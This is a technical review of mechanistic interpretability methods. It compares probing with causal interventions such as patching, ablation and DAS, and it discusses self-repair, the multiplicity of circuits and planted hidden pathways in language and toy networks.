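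Therefore, if two networks have the same states and outputs on every natural input, their outputs also match after any edit that ends in a natural state. For example, in networks A to D on the input −1, patching both hidden units with their values from the input +1 gives the state (+1, +1), and all four networks output +1. Patching only h1 makes some of their outputs differ, but it gives the state (+1, −1), which neither input produces.

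The disagreement is about which correlations a researcher may break. If being unnatural were enough to disqualify an edited state, researchers couldn't use any of the edits that could separate A from B. It would also follow that A and B don't differ in any way worth knowing about, even though B gives h1 a weight of zero.

Jazayeri and Afraz propose keeping the correlations inside the component under study and breaking its correlations with everything else. For a transformer, this might mean replacing the whole activation at one position with another natural one instead of changing single coordinates. Shih and colleagues did this at a single layer in their translation and verb-tense experiments, using the activation from the correct prompt. The replacement achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. Because the replacement was natural, its failure is more informative than the failure of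 an arbitrary edit would be. It suggests that the model needs information from beyond that position and layer to do the task.

This rule requires the researcher to know what the components are, which is often the thing in question. It also doesn't exclude hidden pathways. Network D outputs max(h1, h2), and there are two ways to build it from a ReLU unit:

- h2 + ReLU(h1 − h2)
- h1 + ReLU(h2 − h1)

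Both formulas give the same output for every value of h1 and h2, and in both the ReLU unit is silent on natural inputs, where h1 and h2 are equal. Patching h1 to +1 on the input −1 produces an output of +1 in both versions. In the first, the patch switches on the silent unit, which raises the output from −1 to +1. In the second, the unit stays silent and h1 affects the output through the same path as on natural inputs. Because the outputs always match, no edit to h1 and h2 can distinguish the versions unless the ReLU unit is also recorded during the patched run. Grant and colleagues similarly suggest checking which units an edit switches on.

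Another safeguard is to test whether later steps use the edited value correctly. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written text alone, which broke a correlation that always holds in normal runs. The model's next bit followed from the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

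When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer would not do this, and a hidden pathway would have to reproduce the rule for each move. But this model was specially trained to write down its state, so other models may not have a state that researchers can edit so cleanly.

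## Does readable information predict what the network uses?

Network B is an invented example, with weights chosen so that its output ignores a unit that a probe reads perfectly. If training rarely produces such networks, a good probe score would still be decent evidence that a network uses the information. Researchers can check this by running a probe and an intervention on the same activations.

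### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained probes to predict these labels from activations. The network can't have learned the random labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

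On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it does almost as well on random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. The task gives each word the same label in every sentence, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label. Even without this problem, high selectivity would show only that the property is decodable.

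### Information that training did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for properties that a network has no reason to use. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of these networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe then distinguished past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

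Most of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which had been taken from an earlier model. When a network of this type had to learn its embeddings from scratch, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks can evidently carry information because it came in with the input and training didn't remove it. Transformers seem especially prone to this, because whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

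The design shows that using tense would not have helped the networks in training, but establishing that their outputs don't depend on tense requires editing the tense information inside them.

### Deleting what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made such edits to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the final layer, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they let BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

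| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
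| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% without any edit, and deleting phrase boundaries did not lower it, even though they were easy to read. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across properties, although they tested only six, too few to rule one out. The result for grammatical relations is also weaker than it looks, because removing 738 directions from activations with 768 entries destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

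In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. Whether BERT "uses" this information therefore depends on the task. The result also depends on the method of deletion. In a later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal did more damage than the original procedure in two of three cases. This did not happen with two more precise methods.

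### Readable but inert, effective but hard to read

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between the information that can be read from a network and the information it uses. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles in simple images, and it learned to do this without error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also has a CLS token, which collects information from the whole image for the final prediction.

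In one experiment, object A appeared in two images and object B in only one of them. The researchers patched A's token from the two-object image into the one-object image. A was already there, so the patch should have changed nothing, but at the middle layers it raised the count from 1 to 2. The reverse patch lowered it from 2 to 1. Linear probes could read the count only poorly from object tokens at those layers. In the final layers, probes read it from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer had any effect. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the count only in the final layers.

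Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention carries the count from the object tokens to the CLS token. Object tokens in late layers would then hold leftover copies of the count, and patching the CLS token too early would fail because later layers are still writing to it. If the prediction depends only on the CLS token, as in the standard design, the architecture alone guarantees that object tokens have no effect at the very end of the network.

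The probe may have read the middle layers poorly partly because it had to give the exact count, while the patch only had to move the count towards another image's. When the researchers patched a rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle, the count rose to 2 but never to 3. A rough signal that other objects are present would explain both results. This case is also evidence against Elazar and colleagues' rule that a model can't use information if a probe reads it no better than chance. The rule holds only if the probe can detect every form the information might take.

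Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two methods on 14 language models completing rhyming couplets. After a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the larger models' activations at the line break generally contained information about the coming rhyme. The researchers replaced the line-break activations at every layer with those from the same line ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, 67% of the completions then rhymed with the new word, compared with between 0% and 7% in the other 13 models. Replacing the activations at the last word of the line changed the rhyme in most of those 13 models, so they apparently used the information at that word when producing a rhyme.

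The models that failed this test included the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, in which probes had found the rhyme at the line break. The study used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is large. The patch replaced everything at that position, so it can't have missed the relevant direction.

Older work on BERT found the same pattern with grammar. A probe can read whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from every word in the sentence. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček used interventions to show, in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, that BERT relies on this information only in the subject and in words that agree with it. The probing measures of the time could not identify those words. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports that probes could detect relative clauses at every layer of BERT, but that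 editing this information changed BERT's agreement errors as predicted only at the middle layers.

A probe may also detect something that only accompanies the property it is meant to detect. For example, while a model reasons towards an answer, a probe for the final answer may detect the candidate that the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping internal states often changed the next candidate mentioned, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

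### What a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, even when the model is told to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, then ranked them again by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

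The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower on statements the researchers had not used for the rankings, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

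The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's readings, without looking at the model's answers. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, more than removing 16 shared features did. Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is, and a feature that stays at zero contributes nothing to either the probe or the model. Choosing features by the gradient ranking alone was no better, with 5.4% of answers flipped. Because both rankings are unreliable, the small overlap between them is weak evidence of how much of the information read by the probe is also used by the model.

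### A direction between text and images

Probing and intervention agreed in one model studied in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took models trained on text and images, subtracted the average image representation from the average text representation, and removed the resulting direction while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. A probe along the same direction also did best at that layer.

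In BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, removing the direction for the generation route lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logical ones. For the understanding route, a probe along the direction was 73% accurate, but removing it did not lower accuracy more on spatial problems than on the others. Removing 16 directions from that route lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and by 32.3 on the controls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the route's spatial information is entangled with general abilities. This result doesn't show that the information is unused, because an edit that also damages general abilities can't isolate the role of spatial information.

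### When the edit is at fault

Jazayeri and Afraz's warning about edits that have no effect applies to artificial networks too. Zhang and colleagues tried removing the text-image direction from the larger Chameleon-30B with 19 combinations of layers and strengths, and none had a selective effect. They then recalculated the direction by passing images through the model's own image tokenizer, as in normal use. The new direction differed substantially from the old one, and removing it at the middle layers hurt performance on spatial problems 33.2 points more than on logical ones.

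An edit that changes too few components can also make it look as if none of them matters. Ma and Rui patched single attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and found no measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word also did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

The edit can also be too weak to show an effect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested Pythia models at eight points in training. Probes read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest point, but steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it becomes causal. But the standard edit added a vector of length 1, while the activations' natural size along that direction grew up to 57-fold. Xun compared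 this edit with random vectors of the same length, but those would also fail if all edits of that size are too small to matter. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at the other strengths tested. Still, the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for steering, as Bajwa and Poesio found. Early in training, the larger models' answers were also barely better than chance, which left little behaviour to steer.

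Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking the edit before interpreting its effect. They train separate validation probes on data not used to design the edit. An edit is complete if these probes then read the intended new value, and selective if their readings of other properties stay the same. Each is scored from 0 to 1. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.

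One experiment compared two ways of editing the subject's number (singular or plural) in BERT's final layer. The deletion procedure from amnesic probing scored only 0.33 for completeness. The other method used the same classifiers to push the activation to the opposite number. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, and at most settings it made BERT prefer the wrong verb form almost every time. The low score for deletion may be partly unfair, because no English subject lacks a number and the validation probes had never seen such a state. That is also a reason to prefer changing a value to deleting it.

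### What would settle the matter for one property

Showing that a network uses a property is the easier task. It requires a behaviour that the model performs well and that is impossible without the property, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) recommends. The researcher changes the property to another natural value and uses validation probes to confirm that the edit was complete and selective. The output should then change to match the new value. For example, if the subject changes from "boy" to "boys", BERT should switch from "locks" to "lock". A drop in accuracy would not be enough.

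To show that a network does not use a readable property, the researcher has to edit every place where the property is readable, both separately and together, in case one copy serves as a backup for another. The same kind of edit should also be shown to have an effect somewhere else, as the rhyme patch did in Gemma-3-27B. The researcher also has to decide in advance how small an effect counts as none. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* set no such limit for its swaps, so it draws no conclusion from the unchanged final answers.

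Even then, the result covers only the behaviours, inputs and edits tested. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found strong evidence that BERT uses the information it studied, but acknowledges that its method could never prove that a network doesn't use some information. The wiring can sometimes prove this, as it does for h1 in network B and for the object tokens after a vision transformer's last layer.

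## How many explanations survive in networks small enough to check?

In a network with only a few neurons, a researcher can list every candidate explanation and test them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on simple logic gates. The usual tests in interpretability research almost never narrowed the candidates to a single explanation. The theorem that any algorithm fits a network under some invertible map can't explain this result, because the study only allowed maps that assign each step of an algorithm to particular neurons.

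### Searching for circuits and for algorithms

The paper's main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers listed the possible circuits and ran each one as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted. Of these circuits, 85 gave the same answer as the full network on every input. They then tried to label every neuron in these 85 circuits with a logic gate, treating activations above a chosen cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0. They found 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

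The algorithm search started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. Each assignment of neurons to steps was tested with patches and counted as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%. Just two candidate formulas produced 159 perfect assignments, with some for each formula, after applying a condition meant to keep only minimal ones.

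Only the algorithm search used patching. The circuit search deleted everything outside the circuit but never changed a value inside it, and the researchers judged the labels on activations from ordinary inputs. The 45,543 labellings therefore don't show how many explanations would survive intervention. Across networks of this size trained on a single gate, the circuit search found about 107,000 labelled circuits on average and the algorithm search about ten perfect assignments. The gap is very large, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the algorithm search only considered formulas built from AND, OR and NOT.

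As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts include only circuits that left out at least 30% of the components, and both sets of medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

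Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits with zero error. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. This experiment used no patching either, and the part they searched was as small as the XOR network.

### What the surviving explanations disagree about

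Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. They list the surviving explanations for a second XOR network, some of which differ only slightly.

One circuit in this network has 24 consistent labellings. Some of them differ only in where the researcher cuts a graded activation. One neuron is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on:

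| Inputs that are on | Neuron's activation | Label with cut-off −0.003 | Label with cut-off 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. Both labels are accurate, but "roughly counts the inputs" would be a fuller description.

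Other labellings use the same cut-offs but assign different gates. If p and q are the labels of the two neurons that feed the output neuron, the output neuron computes "not p" in one labelling and "q and not p" in another. These gates give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, which no input produces in this circuit. A patch could create that combination and show which gate is right.

The algorithm search considered 56 formulas for XOR in this network. Four passed, with 12 perfect assignments in total. In all 12, one first-layer neuron stands for whether both inputs are on, and one or both of the others stand for whether at least one is on. Two of the four formulas are "at least one, and not both" and "neither 'both' nor 'none'". Swapping the names of 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The other two formulas repeat a step, which is possible because two neurons carry the same information.

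Interventions therefore settled most of what a reader would want to know about this network. They may also have corrected the circuit search. If the paper numbers the neurons the same way in both lists, half of the 24 labellings give two first-layer neurons the opposite of the roles they have in every perfect assignment.

### What makes the set smaller

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six gates at once. As they added gates, the number of explanations fell significantly only up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Training to a very low error also slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.

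Researchers can also intervene on the parts that an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a good explanation should justify each omission causally. Suppose that only the sign of the output counts in Network C, which outputs the average of h1 and h2. Run alone, h1 contributes +½ when x is +1 and −½ when x is −1, so it always gives the right sign and has zero circuit error. The same is true of h2. But if x is +1 and a researcher patches in h2's value from x = −1, the full network's output falls to 0, whereas the explanation that leaves out h2 predicts no change. Patching h1 rules out the circuit with h2 alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both units survives.

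Extreme values can make such a test unreliable. Any excluded unit with a non-zero connection to the output can change the answer if the researcher sets it high enough, so extreme values would rule out almost every circuit. Setting units inside a circuit to extreme values may also make good and bad circuits give the same output, if those units flatten out at high values.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other. In network D, which outputs the larger of h1 and h2, swapping the two units changes nothing, so explanations that differ only by that swap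 are equally simple.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because the researchers deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks: apply the same method to networks with random weights. If B random networks are tested and m of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

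p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the trained network has to outperform all of them to get p below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, they were significantly better only at the middle layers.

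This check removes explanations that would fit almost any network, but it can't choose between two that fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests two remedies, depending on the cause. If the method is so flexible that many explanations fit the data, researchers should restrict the explanations they allow. If the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, they need more varied interventions.

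### Why an ablation can have no effect

Ablation is also hard to interpret in networks with several sufficient pathways. In network D, ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output for the input +1, but ablating both does. Someone who tested the units one at a time on this input would conclude that the network uses neither.

Ablating one component of a language model can also change what the others do, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. A standard example uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, several attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head's contribution to the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after researchers removed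 the main name movers. Ablating the backup head alone would therefore make it seem unimportant, and ablating the main heads would understate how much they normally contribute.

The compensation can be gradual and come from more than one source. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect.

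After an ablation, the weights stay fixed and the later layers compute with different inputs, although the word "repair" suggests that the network notices the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to a word's score and a later head always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 2. Ablating the first head lowers the score by 2 rather than 3, because the later head still follows the same rule and now has nothing to subtract.

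Whichever account is right, a null result from one ablation doesn't show that a component is unused. A better test is to remove the main components first and then measure how much more damage each further ablation does. Ablating backups that looked unimportant in the intact model should then have a visible effect.

Ablation can also make a component look more specific than it is. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because these activations barely varied between questions. The experiment therefore gave no sign that the neurons carried information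 about any particular city.

### Do different circuits in language models have different mechanisms?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain in the story whose hero is Simba. Yavuz patched in activations from a question about the first step alone, to make the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across three models, this changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz checked these pairs by comparing the scores of the two answers, not by having the model write a reply.

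Two separate sets of neurons seem to reflect one mechanism rather than two explanations, because the neurons' effects roughly added up and separate sets were more common when the model only slightly favored the right answer. Similarly, if 12 people push a car and any five can move it, many groups are sufficient but there is only one mechanism. Yavuz noticed the link between separate sets and the model's confidence after seeing some of the results, so it needs a fresh test.

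*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) turns a similar idea into a proof. If components contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an answer's score, then the first and last together contribute 5, and so do the middle two. The number of subsets grows so fast with the size of a model that some very different subsets must have nearly equal totals. As long as the model's answer outscores the alternatives by a clear margin, these subsets give the same prediction.

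In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections work differently. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees A B C D, some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. To find each circuit, they removed connections one at a time and left out those that hardly affected the output. They ran three searches per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, which gave 75 circuits.

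In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search and the particular words drawn. Connections that appeared in only one condition were not specialised for it, since adding them to the connections found in all five conditions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

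Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from memory, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence that circuits can look different without working differently, but weaker evidence that they are interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers also patched the whole state at the final position from one band to another, and the model's output followed the patch at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. However, they report the result for the layer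 where patching worked best, which was the last layer or close to it. The state there already contains nearly everything that determines the next word, so a high score is expected.

Copying also requires the same rule for common and rare words, so there was little reason to expect different mechanisms. Circuits may differ more in other settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different reasonable analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole attention heads and layers largely recur across examples of a task, but different tasks share many of the same parts. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but vary more between examples.

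The method used to score a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. A small circuit can therefore appear sufficient because connections outside it contribute to its accuracy.

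### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Having several surviving explanations isn't a problem when they agree about everything the user intends to do. Any of the XOR network's perfect circuits can be used to predict its answers, but someone who plans to edit the network can't choose freely among them, because two labellings that match on every input can predict different results from a patch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when some explanation answers every question correctly, considering fewer questions can't reduce the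 number of perfect explanations.

The paper recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations instead of picking one. Nobody can list that set for a large model, but researchers can repeat a search several times and report what the results have in common. In the second XOR network, the 12 perfect assignments differ on which formula the network computes and which of two similar neurons matters, but in all of them the same neuron registers that both inputs are on.

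## How often do interventions give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

Repeating a search doesn't protect against finding the wrong mechanism if every run finds the same route and the network never uses it on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when gradient descent chooses which direction to patch, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

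### A dispute over patching a single direction

The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units. On input x, h1 and h3 both equal x, and h2 is 0. The output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x because h3 carries the signal. A probe would read x perfectly from h1, but the output doesn't depend on h1. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning that it never varies, although changing it by hand would change the output.

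Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between h1 and h2, with x = 5 as the source and x = 1 as the base. The two hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ along the patched direction only because h1 differs, but the patch spreads the change over both units and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of x = 5, but h3 is still 1. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B have the same structure.

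Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. To do this, the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information into the residual stream, and heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP, a small network applied separately at each position, sits between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so the hidden activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output.

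DAS still found a direction among the hidden units that reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7%. Keeping only the part of the direction that the output weights respond to gave a reduction of 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 units slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Similar tests in the residual stream gave much larger reductions of 141% for a direction, 128% for its relevant part and 124% for the whole stream. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

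Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which their group had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to h3 in the three-unit network, the direction both sides regard as faithful. The part of the h3 direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only this part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would also count as an illusion by this test.

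That calculation leaves the part at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such parts to length 1. Rescaling makes h3 look better, with a patched output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make h3 look even worse. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both parts lie along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and h3 keeps 20%. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this network, as Wu and colleagues maintain, but it may be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

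They also point out that the patch in GPT-2 changed the preferred name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in log-odds can be misleading, since a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the log-odds. But GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% reduction in log-odds would bring those odds down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect but too small to change most answers.

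Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the answer to a factual question, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so it provides little evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. One could describe the MLP in GPT-2 as carrying two signals about name position that cancel each other, just as x − x + x equals x. The misleading patch would then change one signal but not the other. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their small network, rotating the axes lets the misleading direction take the place of h3. They still think cancelling signals are the less likely explanation for GPT-2, partly because they could find an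 even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This seems their strongest argument, because a direction that works in a random layer is poor evidence that training put anything there.

### Planting hidden pathways

Neither side could check its claims against a known mechanism, so Liu and Chen added hidden pathways of their own to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

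Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value u·x takes on any benchmark prompt. If u·x never exceeds 3 on those prompts and b is 3.2, the unit always outputs 0. An edit that pushes u·x up to 4 makes it output 0.8, and the pathway converts this into a push on the model's answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and tried four types of pathway:

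- new units that are silent on every benchmark prompt;
- extra input to one existing neuron;
- extra input to 64 existing neurons;
- extra input to 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual.

The study ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The interventions included ordinary patches, average differences multiplied by up to five, and several versions of DAS. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the answer that the edit was meant to produce. Each successful intervention was then repeated with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer changed back, the success was due to the wrong mechanism.

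The obvious warning sign that an intervention gave the right answer through the wrong mechanism is an edited state far from every natural one. Liu and Chen measured the edited state's distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states. They used AUROC to score how well each distance detected these wrong-mechanism successes.

On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distances scored somewhat better, from 0.53 to 0.84, when the researchers included failed interventions and looked for any edit whose outcome depended mainly on a planted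 pathway. Distance can therefore help detect that an edit has activated something unusual, but it is a poor way to decide which successes to trust.

This is a problem for software that uses distance as a warning. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying the reward models that score responses during training, labels a patch pernicious if the patched state is far from natural ones and the effect is large. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's experiments, a version of that distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful interventions.

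### Testing what happens after the edit

Liu and Chen instead record the range of values that each neuron in the later layers takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the edited run while keeping each of these neurons within its range. If the model's preference for the answer shrinks, the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur naturally. Their score is the lost preference divided by the model's typical preference on natural prompts.

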